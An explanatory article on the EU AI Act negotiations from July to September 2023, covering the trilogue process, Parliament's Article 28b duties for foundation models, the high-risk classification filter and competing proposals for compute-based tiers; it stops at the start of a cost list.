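# The EU AI Act from July to September 2023: the first negotiations under Spain's presidency and the proposals for tiered rules on foundation models

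## The three drafts of the AI Act and how a trilogue merges them

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. It applies to organisations that develop AI systems for the EU market or use them in their work there, including companies from outside the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the first draft on 21 April 2021. The Council, in which the governments of the member states sit, and the directly elected European Parliament then had to agree on a text. The Council adopted its own version on 6 December 2022 and Parliament followed on 14 June 2023. Over the summer of 2023, negotiators began to turn the three drafts into one law. Spain, which chaired the Council from 1 July to the end of the year, spoke for the governments. One of the harder questions was what to do about AI models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which can do many different tasks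 and for which the Commission had written no rules.

### A law about uses

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) aimed to address the risks of "specific uses of AI", which it ranked in four levels.

The Commission wanted to ban the uses in the top tier. Its examples, which the EEAS (the EU's diplomatic service) also published, included social scoring by governments and talking toys that encourage children to do dangerous things. The next tier covered a list of high-risk uses, including recruiting staff, scoring credit, admitting students and deciding on asylum applications. A company that develops a system for one of these purposes and puts it on the market, which the Act calls the "provider", would have to manage the system's risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works and make human oversight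 possible. The employer or bank that used the system (Parliament called it the "deployer") would have lighter duties. For chatbots, the only requirement was that people could know they were talking to a machine. The Commission proposed no new duties for the rest, such as spam filters and AI in video games. It expected the "vast majority" of AI systems to belong to this last group, in a passage that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reprinted.

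Most of the high-risk duties depend on a system's intended purpose. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), for instance, requires providers to identify the risks most likely to arise from that purpose and to test whether the system performs consistently with it. This works for a program that ranks job applicants, because its maker knows who will use it and who could be harmed. The maker of a large language model knows neither, since one customer may use the model to write birthday poems and another to rank job applicants. If the law regulates only uses, the whole burden falls on the company that built the ranking tool, which did not train the model and usually cannot see the training data. Treating the model itself as high-risk because somebody might use it for hiring would put the same duties on it even when it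 is used to write poems.

BusinessEurope, the employers' confederation, described the Commission's design correctly when it argued before the Council's vote that broad rules on general-purpose AI would defy "the logic of the risk-based approach" and pointed out that the Commission had left such systems out. But somebody has to be responsible for a fault in the model, and both the Council and Parliament concluded that its developer should bear at least part of that responsibility.

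### The Council puts off the details

The law firm Taylor Wessing traces how the governments' position on general-purpose AI changed over three presidencies. Slovenia, which held the presidency in late 2021, added an article that left general-purpose AI as such outside the Act, so duties arose only when someone put it to a regulated use. France then proposed certain duties for any general-purpose system that might be used as a high-risk system or as part of one. National experts discussed the French text on 17 May 2022, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*, half a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Czech presidency went further and brought the draft to a vote. Ministers backed it unanimously, according to the Council of the European Union's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council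 (Telecommunications), 6 December 2022* (2022).

Under Articles 4a to 4c of the Council's draft, a general-purpose system that customers may use for a high-risk purpose would have to meet the high-risk requirements. The obligation would apply only once the Commission had adopted an implementing act, a piece of secondary legislation adapting those requirements to general-purpose AI. The Commission would have up to 18 months after the law entered into force to write it. Because general-purpose systems have no single intended purpose, the Council had providers read "intended purpose" as any possible high-risk use. Providers would check their own compliance, without an outside assessor, and would have to give companies that build high-risk products on their systems the information those companies need.

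Article 4c exempts a provider from Article 4b if its instructions rule out all high-risk uses. The provider must do this in good faith and must not have sufficient reason to think that people may misuse the system. It is hard to see how the maker of a popular language model could honestly claim to meet these conditions. Still, the Council set no test for good faith, and a provider that learns of misuse has some discretion, since its countermeasures must be "necessary and proportionate".

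The Council of the European Union defended the implementing act by saying that member states would "keep the final say" on how the requirements applied. Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry association, objected that such a central question should be settled in the law itself, not by the EU's administration. The objection was reasonable, because a company reading the Council's draft could tell that duties were coming but had little way of knowing how heavy they would be.

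### Foundation models, general-purpose AI and generative AI

Parliament finished its draft six months after the Council, so it could take ChatGPT into account. It passed the draft by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the official summary of the vote. Arnold & Porter's *Three's Company* (2023) counts 771 amendments to the Commission's proposal. They include definitions that overlap in a confusing way.

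The European Parliament (2023) defined a foundation model as an AI model "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. It defined a general-purpose AI system as one that people can use in and adapt to many applications "for which it was not intentionally and specifically designed". It defined generative AI as foundation models used in systems built specifically to produce content such as text, images, audio or video.

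GPT-4 is a foundation model. ChatGPT, which OpenAI built on it, is a general-purpose AI system, and it is also generative AI because it produces text. A recruitment firm could also build a tool on GPT-4 that only ranks applicants. That single purpose is high-risk, so the firm would become the provider of a high-risk system. Parliament's Article 28 would then oblige OpenAI to give the firm the documentation, technical access or other help it needs to comply.

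An image generator trained from scratch on photographs of kitchens, and able to draw only kitchens, is generative AI in everyday speech, but it falls outside the rules for foundation models in Parliament's draft. The preamble excludes models that are built for a narrow set of applications and cannot be adapted to a wide range of tasks, because Parliament considered them easier to interpret and so less unpredictable. If the same company had instead adapted a large, general image model to draw kitchens, it would have had to follow the rules for generative AI.

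The Council also used the term general-purpose AI, but defined it differently, as a system that the provider intends to perform "generally applicable functions" such as speech recognition or translation. A simple translation engine could therefore count as general-purpose AI under the Council's draft without being a foundation model under Parliament's. Lawyers also disagreed about how the two terms relate. Arnold & Porter describe foundation models as a type of general-purpose AI, whereas Taylor Wessing describe general-purpose AI as a product built on a foundation model. The preamble to Parliament's draft supports Taylor Wessing's reading.

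### Article 28b, duty by duty

Parliament put the duties for foundation models into a new Article 28b. They fall on the provider of the model, who has to meet them before putting it on the market, whether the model comes as a stand-alone product, inside another product, through a paid online interface or under an open-source licence. The second paragraph contains seven duties, which the European Parliament lettered (a) to (g):

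- (a) The provider has to show that it has identified and reduced the risks it could reasonably foresee, whether to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, to the environment, or to democracy and the rule of law. This work starts before development and goes on throughout it. The provider also documents the risks that it could not remove.
- (b) It may train only on datasets that it has governed properly, which means above all examining whether the sources are suitable and whether they contain biases.
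- (c) It has to design the model for "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (roughly, how readily people can correct it), safety and cybersecurity over the model's whole life, and to assess these through extensive testing and other suitable methods.
- (d) It has to apply standards for saving energy and resources, though only after those standards exist, and to build the model so that operators can measure and log its consumption.
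- (e) It writes technical documentation and intelligible instructions, so that companies building on the model can meet their own duties.
- (f) It sets up a quality management system, meaning internal procedures that ensure and document compliance. Parliament left providers room to experiment here.
- (g) It registers the model in a public EU database.

The provider then keeps the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years.

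A fourth paragraph adds three duties for generative AI. Providers must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system; the preamble also refers to openness about content being machine-generated. They must train and design the model with adequate safeguards against output that breaks EU law, without harming freedom of expression. They must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of copyrighted training data. Parliament did not say how much detail would be sufficient. A developer that trains on billions of web pages could take the phrase to mean a short list of sources or something close to an inventory, and the two would differ greatly in cost.

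Arnold & Porter noted that the list resembles the duties for high-risk systems, although Parliament said in its preamble that it was not classing foundation models as high-risk. The list is less strict in one respect, since points (a) and (c) mention independent experts only as an example of a suitable method, and a provider could in principle do all the testing itself. Parliament explained that expertise in assessing such models was lacking and that methods for outside audits were still under development.

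Article 28b also doesn't distinguish between models by size, so a small open-source language model would have the same seven duties as GPT-4. Parliament did define "large training runs" as the production of powerful models with computing resources "above a very high threshold", but the article attaches no duties to that definition. Later proposals for tiers were meant to change this uniform treatment.

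The Council and Parliament disagreed about what should trigger the duties, as well as how strict they should be. The Council's duties depended on whether a system might end up in a high-risk use, and a provider could try to avoid them by excluding such uses. Parliament's duties applied to every foundation model whatever its use, and providers could not opt out. Only the energy standards had to wait for a later act of the Commission. Arnold & Porter expected negotiators to work from Parliament's version because it was the fullest of the three.

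### Inside a trilogue

The three institutions agree on one text in a negotiation called a trilogue. The EU treaties do not provide for this informal procedure, but most EU laws now pass this way. The word also refers to each meeting of the politicians in charge. The first such meeting on the AI Act took place on 14 June 2023, the day of Parliament's vote, and the second on 18 July.

The working paper is a table with four columns. Three contain the institutions' positions, line by line, and negotiators add the compromise text to the fourth as they agree on it. The Commission's column had no provisions on general-purpose models, so negotiators had to choose mainly between the Council's Article 4b and Parliament's Article 28b. In a later note, the Council of the European Union also presents these as the two options and says both institutions aimed to share responsibility more fairly among the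 companies involved. Between the political meetings, officials and advisers from the three institutions hold technical meetings, where they settle the wording of points with little disagreement and pass the rest up to the politicians.

Both negotiating teams are limited in what they can agree to. Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei of Italy and Dragoș Tudorache of Romania, started from Parliament's text of 14 June and needed a majority for any deal. Spain's starting mandate was the Council's draft of December 2022. When the presidency wants to move away from such a mandate, it first consults the national experts in the Telecom Working Party, who had gone through the Act line by line since 2021. It then asks Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors, for new instructions. A presidency that is willing to compromise may therefore still be unable to offer anything.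 Once the negotiators reach a deal, the Council and the full Parliament both have to approve it.

The Commission officially mediates between Parliament and the Council, but it is hardly neutral. It wrote the first draft, and under the Council's version it would also have written the detailed rules for general-purpose AI. It can influence the talks through its expertise and by proposing compromise wording, but only Parliament and the Council vote on the final law.

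The negotiations take place in private, and the institutions do not usually publish the four-column document, either during the talks or afterwards. The European Ombudsman recommended in 2016 that they publish it, and in 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that Parliament must give access to documents from ongoing trilogues when someone specifically requests them. Critics say the secrecy favours well-connected lobbyists. Much of what outsiders know about the talks in the summer of 2023 therefore comes from leaked papers and the reporters who obtained them, chiefly Luca Bertuzzi of the news site Euractiv.

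The EU AI Act Newsletter, a short biweekly digest of such reporting and of commentary on the law, is a useful contemporary record. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology and was also campaigning on the Act. In its published position for the trilogues, the institute backed Parliament's decision to put most responsibility on the builders of general-purpose AI and called for outside assessment of their systems.

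## What the negotiators settled and left open by the end of September 2023

By the end of September, officials had agreed on large parts of the Act's administrative rules, such as those on documentation for high-risk systems and market supervision. They had not agreed on what counts as AI and were still arguing about which systems are high-risk. They had put off the rules for foundation models.

### From the options paper to the third trilogue

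Spain wanted a deal before the end of 2023, according to Linklaters' *Spanish EU presidency and the AI Act* (2023), and the European elections of June 2024 gave the other institutions a reason to hurry too. On 29 June, two days before its presidency began, Spain asked the other governments where they stood on four disputes. These were the definition of AI, the test for high-risk systems, the list of high-risk uses and an assessment of effects on fundamental rights, according to Ceraulo and Reis (2023) in *CDT Europe's AI Bulletin*, a newsletter of the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology.

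The national experts in the Telecom Working Party spent all of 5 July on the Act. On 10 July Spain sent the governments a note with the texts that were ready and the concessions it wanted to be able to make. It put both to the ambassadors in Coreper on 14 July. At the second trilogue on 18 July, negotiators confirmed some of the less controversial parts of the law and found a compromise on most of the innovation chapter.

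Spain's general election on 23 July gave neither the left nor the right a majority, and Pedro Sánchez's government stayed on as a caretaker until November. The technical work continued. Officials met ten times between the July trilogue and 25 September, close to the 13 summer meetings that Ceraulo and Reis had reported were planned. On 19 September Brando Benifei briefed Parliament's internal market committee. Parliament and the Council were by then close to a deal on test settings for new AI, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European Parliament and EU Council negotiators close in on agreement*. Spain finished consulting the national experts on 20 September, sent out a second note on 25 September and asked Coreper for a new mandate on 29 September, three days before the third trilogue opened in Strasbourg.

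### Green, yellow and red rows

Both notes contain long extracts from the four-column table, with a colour for each row. Officials had provisionally agreed on the wording of the green and yellow rows, though Parliament still had to make final checks on the yellow ones. Red rows had to wait until the politicians settled a larger question, such as the bans, the exceptions for police, the supervisory structure or the treatment of foundation models. Officials also put square brackets around single phrases that depended on one of these questions.

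In the note of 10 July, the Council of the European Union listed three blocks as ready: the duties of providers and other companies in the supply chain, the bodies that carry out external assessments, and the rules on standards, conformity assessment and certificates. Most of the compromises were small. The Commission and the Council wanted certificates to last up to five years and Parliament wanted four, so the officials chose five for AI in regulated products and four for the listed high-risk uses. Parliament also won a duty to make high-risk systems accessible to people with disabilities. The negotiators had not agreed on Article 47, which would let authorities allow a system onto the market before its assessment for reasons such as public security.

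By 25 September the Council of the European Union could add most of the core requirements for high-risk systems to the list of settled provisions. These included risk management, data quality, technical documentation and record-keeping (Articles 8 to 12). It could also add the EU database, market surveillance and most of the closing articles. The list did not yet include the articles on transparency towards users, human oversight and accuracy (Articles 13 to 15).

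The officials traded concessions on risk management, for example. The Council's draft tied the risk analysis to a system's intended purpose. Under the compromise, providers would also have to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, as Parliament wanted. In return, Parliament accepted the Council's limit to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The officials had not agreed whether the risks should include harm to democracy and the environment, so that text stayed in brackets.

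The officials had also tentatively set the dates when the Act would apply. The Council had asked for a delay of three years, and the Commission and Parliament had asked for two. In the September draft, most of the Act would apply 18 months after entering into force, and the duties for high-risk systems would apply after 24 months.

Officials settled the hiring entry in Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. It covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, notably for targeting job advertisements, screening applications and evaluating candidates. They also accepted Parliament's additions on influencing elections and on catching students who cheat in tests. They had still not agreed on biometrics, several police and border uses, or the recommendation algorithms of the largest social media platforms. Spain asked the governments to drop one of their own exemptions, for small firms that build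 a system for their own use to score credit or price life and health insurance. It argued that the harm to a rejected customer does not depend on the size of the company.

Spain also wanted room to negotiate on the law's scope. It asked whether governments would accept references to democracy and the rule of law in Article 1, a small change to the national security exception, and an exemption for free and open-source components that are not part of a high-risk system.

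### The definition of AI

The Commission had defined AI through a list of techniques in an annex, which it could update on its own. The Council and Parliament both moved the definition into the articles but worded it differently. Ceraulo and Reis describe Parliament's version as the broader one. It follows the OECD's definition, which other governments also use, and covers machine-based systems that operate with varying degrees of autonomy. The Council limited the term to systems that use machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches to infer how to turn inputs into outputs. A simple spreadsheet formula should fall outside the Council's definition, but whether Parliament's covers it would depend on how much autonomy the formula is judged to have.

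According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of a Euractiv report, Spain offered the governments three options for the definition of AI: keep the Council's text, move towards Parliament's, or wait for the OECD to revise its own. Spain and several other governments thought Parliament's wording too broad, but more and more governments preferred to wait. Neither of the two notes put the definition forward for agreement. Parliament and the Council followed the OECD's approach in their deal of December 2023, so waiting probably avoided an argument about wording that the OECD was about to change.

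### Sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised setting where companies can develop and test new AI before they sell it. Parliament wanted every member state to set up at least one. The Council wanted to let each government decide, and eight countries supported that position in the summer, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter. In July Spain suggested that governments accept the obligation but be free to share a sandbox or join one run at EU level.

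The September text requires each member state to make sure that its authorities establish at least one sandbox. A state can do so jointly with other countries or take part in an existing sandbox, as long as its own companies get equivalent coverage. A small country would not need to build a testing programme from scratch.

It was harder to agree on what a company should get for taking part. Parliament wanted a "presumption of conformity", under which authorities would treat a system leaving the sandbox as compliant with the requirements tested there. Spain worried that authorities would lose control over compliance and that the rule would distort competition. Sandbox places are limited, so a company that got one would have an advantage over a rival with an equally safe product. In July, Spain was nevertheless prepared to accept the presumption if the provider had to include the sandbox's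 exit report in its declaration of conformity.

By September the draft no longer contained the presumption. The company would receive written proof of what it had done and an exit report, which inspectors and outside assessors would have to take "positively into account" and use to speed up their work "to a reasonable extent". This seems a sensible compromise, though "to a reasonable extent" is too vague for a company to know how much time it would save.

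Negotiators had not decided whether to allow testing outside a sandbox. The Council wanted to let providers try high-risk systems on real people for up to 12 months. Providers would need to submit a plan to the authorities, normally obtain informed consent, and ensure that people could reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Parliament's draft did not provide for such tests. Spain proposed more control for national authorities and stricter data protection, but the September note left out the two articles concerned, and the question was still undecided in early October, according to Agence Europe's *More and more technical meetings to try to make progress*. Negotiators did not agree to allow such tests, with safeguards, until the final deal, which the European Commission (2023) described in December.

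### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Parliament's Article 29a would require the organisation using a high-risk system, the deployer, to assess it before first use, because a provider can test its software but does not know everywhere it will be used. The deployer would have to describe the system's purpose, where and for how long it would be used, and which groups it was likely to affect. It would also have to check that the use was lawful, identify foreseeable harm to fundamental rights, particularly those of marginalised people, and to the environment, and plan how to reduce that harm. The assessment would also have to state who oversees the system and how people can complain. Wolters Kluwer's *A Deeper Look into the EU AI Act Trilogues* (2023) called the assessment one of the heavier duties for deployers and noted that many may lack the expertise to do it. Parliament also wanted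 deployers to give equality bodies, consumer agencies and other representatives of those affected six weeks to comment.

The Council had nothing comparable in its draft. In the note of 10 July Spain proposed to accept the idea but to shrink it in four ways:

- Only public bodies would have to carry out the assessment.
- They would not need to repeat anything that other laws already require, such as a data protection impact assessment.
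- They would only verify that the provider had met its own duties, and then concentrate on the risks that remained.
- The six-week consultation would become voluntary or disappear.

The first change matters most. If a public hospital and a private bank bought the same program for ranking job applicants, only the hospital would have to assess whether the program disadvantages, for example, older applicants, even though applicants' rights are just as much at stake at the bank. Wolters Kluwer reports that the Council later justified the limit by pointing to a separate law on corporate due diligence, which was to impose similar duties on private companies. That law was still under negotiation, and its final scope was unknown.

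The fundamental rights impact assessment was on the agenda on 18 July, but it was not among the results Spain reported afterwards or the topics for the third trilogue. The Council later proposed three versions, all limited to public authorities. At the end of November, the Council of the EU (2023) still listed the assessment as an open political issue. The December deal included an obligation for deployers to carry it out.

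### The high-risk filter

Under the Commission's proposal, every system intended for a use listed in Annex III was high-risk. This rule was simple, but it covered tools that can do little harm. For example, a company might sell recruiters one program that copies the contents of CVs from PDFs, text files or photographs into a standard form, and another that reads the CVs and ranks the candidates. Both are for recruitment, so both would arguably carry the full high-risk duties, even though much of the work of meeting them would be a waste of money for the first program.

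The Council and Parliament therefore each added a filter, a rule exempting a system in a listed area from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk. Under the Council's version, a listed system would be high-risk unless its output was "purely accessory" to the decision and therefore unlikely to lead to a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Council's preamble gave document management and translation for information as examples. The Commission would have a year after the Act entered into force to specify further cases in an implementing act.

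The converter would probably pass this test. The ranking program probably would not, although its maker could argue that a recruiter reads the ranking and makes the final choice. The Council had partly anticipated this argument. It wrote in the preamble that information based on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics) should not "typically" count as accessory, which leaves providers some room to argue for exceptions.

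Under Parliament's proposal, a listed system would be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm, judged by the combination of severity, intensity, probability and duration, and by whether it could affect one person or many. A provider that saw no such risk would have to send the national authority a reasoned notification, which could be a single page. The authority would have three months to object. The provider could start selling the system in the meantime, but would face a fine for doing so if it had misclassified the system.

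The maker of the converter would need little more than an afternoon to comply with this procedure. The maker of the ranking program could also submit a page arguing, for instance, that its ranking was only advice, and someone at the authority would have to notice the problem. Parliament's test is closer to what matters than the Council's, but it is harder to apply because two honest companies could easily weigh the severity of a harm against its probability differently. An authority with thousands of notifications and few staff might let the deadline pass, though it could still act later if a system turned out to present a risk.

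In July most governments defended the Council's text, according to Ceraulo and Reis. Others were interested in Parliament's approach if it lost the notification or gained binding criteria for the provider's self-assessment. The compromise in the note of 25 September did both. Listed systems would be high-risk by default, but a provider could exempt its system if it met at least one of three conditions:

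- The system performs "a narrow procedural task of low complexity", such as classifying or labelling files.
- It does not replace a human assessment but is meant to confirm or improve an accessory factor in it.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people would always be high-risk, whichever condition it met.

The converter meets the first condition as long as it only copies. If the company adds a feature that labels each applicant "junior" or "senior", the program starts evaluating people and the exemption is in doubt. The ranking program stays high-risk because ranking people by their suitability for a job is profiling. Without the rule on profiling, its maker could claim that sorting candidates merely prepares the recruiter's assessment, and the third condition, read literally, would support this. The exemption could then have covered much of the list,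 since most software that helps people decide can be described as preparation.

Providers would document their reasoning, hand it over on request and register the system in the EU database, with its purpose, the condition they relied on and a short explanation. They would no longer have to notify anyone and wait for a possible objection. Authorities could make checks, order corrections and fine a provider that had misclassified a system to avoid its duties. Spain told the governments that the one remaining difference was that Parliament wanted looser conditions, to give providers more freedom in classifying their systems.

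### The objections to self-assessment

On 7 September, before Spain circulated this version to the ambassadors, 118 civil society organisations called for the Commission's original rule to return. The signatories included the consumer federation BEUC, European Digital Rights and Access Now (BEUC, *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*, 2023). Aszódi (2023) published the text under the same title for the German group AlgorithmWatch. The organisations objected that a company subject to the law could "unilaterally decide" whether the law applied to it. They wanted an objective and legally certain way to determine which systems are high-risk, and they blamed lobbying by technology companies for the change.

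"Unilaterally" overstates the provider's power, because an authority could object under Parliament's draft and overrule the provider under the September compromise. But the provider does decide first whether its system is high-risk, and it has an interest in deciding that it isn't. If it decides wrongly, a rejected applicant is unlikely to find out that software was the reason, let alone that its maker had skipped the required tests. The compromise made this problem worse by dropping the notification, so no official would have to look at a provider's claim before or after the product went on sale.

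The public register partly makes up for this, since journalists and campaigners could search it for doubtful claims. But the draft contained a bracketed exception for exempted systems in biometrics, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and migration. People often cannot choose whether to deal with systems in these areas, and outsiders would have had the least chance of spotting a wrong classification there.

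The organisations' solution also had a drawback. Restoring the Commission's rule would make the converter high-risk again unless legislators rewrote the entry on hiring to exclude it, and they would need to do the same for every harmless tool in every other area. The September compromise, with its fixed conditions and its rule on profiling, was a reasonable answer to this problem, though it would have been better if it had included Parliament's notification requirement.

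In an informal non-paper of 13 October on Articles 6 and 7 and Annex III, Parliament's lawyers criticised the exemptions from high-risk classification. News reports called the paper a legal opinion, but when Schmalenberger asked for a copy, Parliament replied that its Legal Service had not adopted a formal opinion, and then published the non-paper (Schmalenberger, 2023, *The EU Parliament’s legal office opinion on high-risk classification ‘filters’*). According to Digital Watch's *EU’s AI Act*, the leading members of Parliament kept the exemptions despite the criticism and revised the conditions. The Council of the European Union put high-risk classification back on the agenda for the fourth trilogue on 24 October.

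### The rule in force

The final Article 6 keeps the structure of September 2023. In the text that Parliament adopted on 13 March 2024 (Council of the EU, *Position of the European Parliament adopted at first reading*, 2024), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The system must now meet at least one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of something a person has already done, detects patterns or deviations in earlier decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it, or does preparatory work. A system that profiles people still cannot be exempt.

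The converter is therefore exempt, but the ranking program is not. Recital 53 of the Act lists turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. It also confirms that a provider claiming the exemption must document its assessment and register the system, and it calls for Commission guidelines with practical examples.

The European Commission later issued its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). According to Open Legal Blog Archive's *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026), the Commission explains that human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category, though it may matter for the exemption. The maker of a program that ranks job applicants therefore cannot avoid the category simply by pointing out that a recruiter makes the final choice.

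The duties for listed uses such as hiring were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026, negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to postpone the duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to Reed Smith's *Sweet and sour changes to the EU AI Act almost finalized*. The Council and Parliament had not yet formally approved the change when that piece was published. The agreement still requires providers that claim the exemption to register their systems.

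## Proposals for stricter rules on the most capable models

From July 2023, several organisations proposed replacing the uniform duties of Article 28b with a system that divided models into tiers and reserved the heaviest duties for the top tier. The Council of the European Union did not mention tiers in its cover note of 25 September. The Commission raised the idea with the negotiators in early October, and Spain put it in writing two weeks later.

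### Four schemes

On 26 July, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face and three other organisations proposed two classes of foundation models in *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. All foundation models on the market would have to meet the parts of Article 28b on risk assessment, data governance, technical documentation and generative AI. The other duties, including a quality management system, energy logging, and safety and cybersecurity testing, would apply only to models that companies deploy commercially or that exceed a threshold. Exempting the remaining models from safety and cybersecurity testing would be a large concession. The coalition left the threshold to the AI Office, an EU body that Parliament wanted to create, and did not suggest a figure. It also did not count the providers in each class, but it estimated that several hundred open models already met Parliament's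 definition of a foundation model.

The coalition's reasons concerned how volunteers work. EleutherAI was an informal group of researchers for nearly three years, so nobody could have promised to keep its documents for ten years. Such groups also tend to train their models on other people's computers, and only the computers' owners can measure how much electricity a model uses.

*Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (The Future Society, 2023), published by a nonprofit on 27 September, proposed three classes: cutting-edge general-purpose models ("Type-II"), other general-purpose models ("Type-I") and the generative AI systems that companies build on them. Models would move up as their capabilities became more general, and regulators would use training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, as a stand-in for generality. About 10 providers had Type-II models and would have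 to meet every requirement. About 14 had Type-I models and would have to meet some of them. Six providers were in both groups, making about 18 in all. The more than 400 providers of generative systems would have the fewest duties.

The Commission described its own idea only orally, at the trilogue of 2 and 3 October. This account comes from Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023), which quotes a newsletter quoting the news service Contexte. Good practices such as documentation, checking sources and testing would apply to all foundation models. Models and general-purpose systems with "significant impact" might also need evaluations or outside audits. The threshold was unclear, although one source thought size could be a criterion, and there was no estimate of how many providers would be affected. Open Future, a member of the July coalition,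 thought the idea resembled the coalition's proposal. The structure is similar, but the coalition had objected to compulsory outside auditors as costly and often unnecessary.

Spain's paper of 17 October, which the Council of the European Union sent to the ambassadors, contained an outline without legal wording. It had three classes:

- **All foundation models.** Providers would document the model and its training, evaluate it with standard tests and report the results of internal red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They would also inform the companies that build on the model and let them test it.
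- **"Very capable" foundation models.** Before release, outside testers approved by the AI Office would look for weaknesses, and the provider would set up a system to assess and reduce risks. After release, independent auditors would regularly check compliance.
- **General-purpose AI systems "at scale".** Providers of products with 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users would also need outside testers and a system for managing risks. Both figures were provisional.

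A model would count as very capable if the compute used to train it reached a set threshold. Spain wanted to set the threshold at the level it expected of the best models of 2024 and 2025, but it named no number and did not say how many providers would have models above it. A provider whose model reached the threshold would have to notify the AI Office and could argue that the model was not very capable. In exceptional cases, the Office could also classify a model below the threshold as very capable.

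### The argument for compute

The Future Society argues that risk grows with how general a model's capabilities are, that training compute approximates this generality, and that duties should therefore grow with compute. Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as additions.

Risk plausibly grows with generality. A model that can write code, make plans and answer questions about chemistry offers more ways to do harm than one that only translates, and its developer can test a smaller share of them in advance. But in an October non-paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, Google pointed out that a less capable model can be more dangerous if somebody uses it in a high-risk area, or if its developer releases it in a form that lets people remove the safety filters. A narrow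 program for designing toxins would also be dangerous.

The link between compute and generality is weaker. The Future Society chose compute mainly for practical reasons. Developers know the figure and can predict it before training, because it largely determines the cost. Google accepted that larger models had so far been more capable, but only when the architecture, training method and data stayed the same. It gave good examples in LLaMA and Mistral 7B, small models that performed surprisingly well, and in "distilled" models, which learn from the behaviour of a larger one. Google also cited LoRA, which is a poor example because it makes it cheaper to adapt an existing model that somebody still has to train first.

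Google objected to basing duties on compute, even if compute tracked capability closely. It gave the example of two models trained with the same compute, one of which is much safer because its developer checks the data carefully and keeps testing for safety. A compute threshold would treat both alike. That is true, but the duties are meant to make the careless developer do the same work. Google wanted to classify models by their performance in tests, which it compared to crash tests for cars. However, somebody would have to decide which models to test. A developer can calculate a model's compute before training it but can't run a benchmark until the model exists, and Google admitted that suitable benchmarks were not commonly established.

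Compute is therefore useful as a first filter, provided that regulators can correct its mistakes. Spain's proposal allowed for corrections in both directions.

Google's argument against counting users was stronger. The number is known only after release and keeps changing, and a system with a few users in a critical sector can matter more than one that millions of people use for trivial tasks. Google wanted Spain to drop the category of systems at scale entirely, which goes too far, because a fault in a product with 45 million users can harm far more people than the same fault in one with a thousand.

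Others wanted to sort the models differently. The European AI Forum, the German developer Aleph Alpha and two other companies proposed in *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) that only "closed" models should need outside testing and audits. Providers that published their model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no duties beyond those for all foundation models. Under this rule, a company could publish a dangerous model without an outside test and could not take it back afterwards. In December, researchers at Stanford CRFM, a university centre that studies foundation models, suggested measuring a model's demonstrated impact on society, for instance by counting its paying customers or the high-risk systems built on it. Impact is closer to what matters than compute is, but the stricter duties would start only after many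 people had come to depend on the model.

### Staying below the line

Applying different rules to different classes of AI gives companies a reason to stay in the class with lighter rules. Brakel and Uuk (2023) raised this objection for the Future of Life Institute in July, in *FLI Position Paper*. They argued that Parliament's distinction between foundation models and other general-purpose AI would create "distortionary incentives". For example, a provider might temporarily bar small European firms from building on its system to avoid having it count as a foundation model. Brakel and Uuk preferred one set of duties for all general-purpose AI.

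They listed Anthropic's Claude as a system outside Parliament's category, on the grounds that Anthropic offered it only as a stand-alone product. This is doubtful, because Article 28b also applied to stand-alone models. The general worry that a company could avoid the rules by changing how it offers a model is still reasonable, though it applies more to some of the later schemes than to others. A company cannot reduce a model's training compute by selling it differently, although it could stop training just below the threshold. Spain's threshold for user numbers would have been easier to avoid, because it counted only registered users and a company could have let people use its chatbot without an account.

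### What the duties would cost

Tiers make most sense if the full list of duties is too expensive for small developers. In June, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), in *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, checked how far ten providers already met Parliament's draft. They found 22 requirements in it, chose the 12 they could judge from public information and scored each provider from 0 to 4 on every one. The two lead authors scored independently, then the whole team settled the differences.

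The open model BLOOM scored highest, with 36 of 48 points. Tech Brew (2023) listed 27 for Google's PaLM 2, 25 for GPT-4 and 21 for Meta's LLaMA. Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023) reported 7 for Anthropic and 5 for Aleph Alpha. Many providers did badly on copyright, energy use, risk mitigation and evaluation.

Bommasani and colleagues concluded that compliance was feasible. A developer that matched the better of OpenAI's and BLOOM's scores on each requirement would get 42 points. This figure is a little generous, because one company may struggle to combine open developers' strength in disclosing data and compute with closed developers' strength in controlling how people use their models. The 12 requirements also excluded some of the most demanding ones, including the quality management system, which the open-source coalition considered its biggest obstacle.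 The researchers did not estimate the financial cost of compliance.

The Future Society (2023), in *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis*, did so in December. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP it added up three items:

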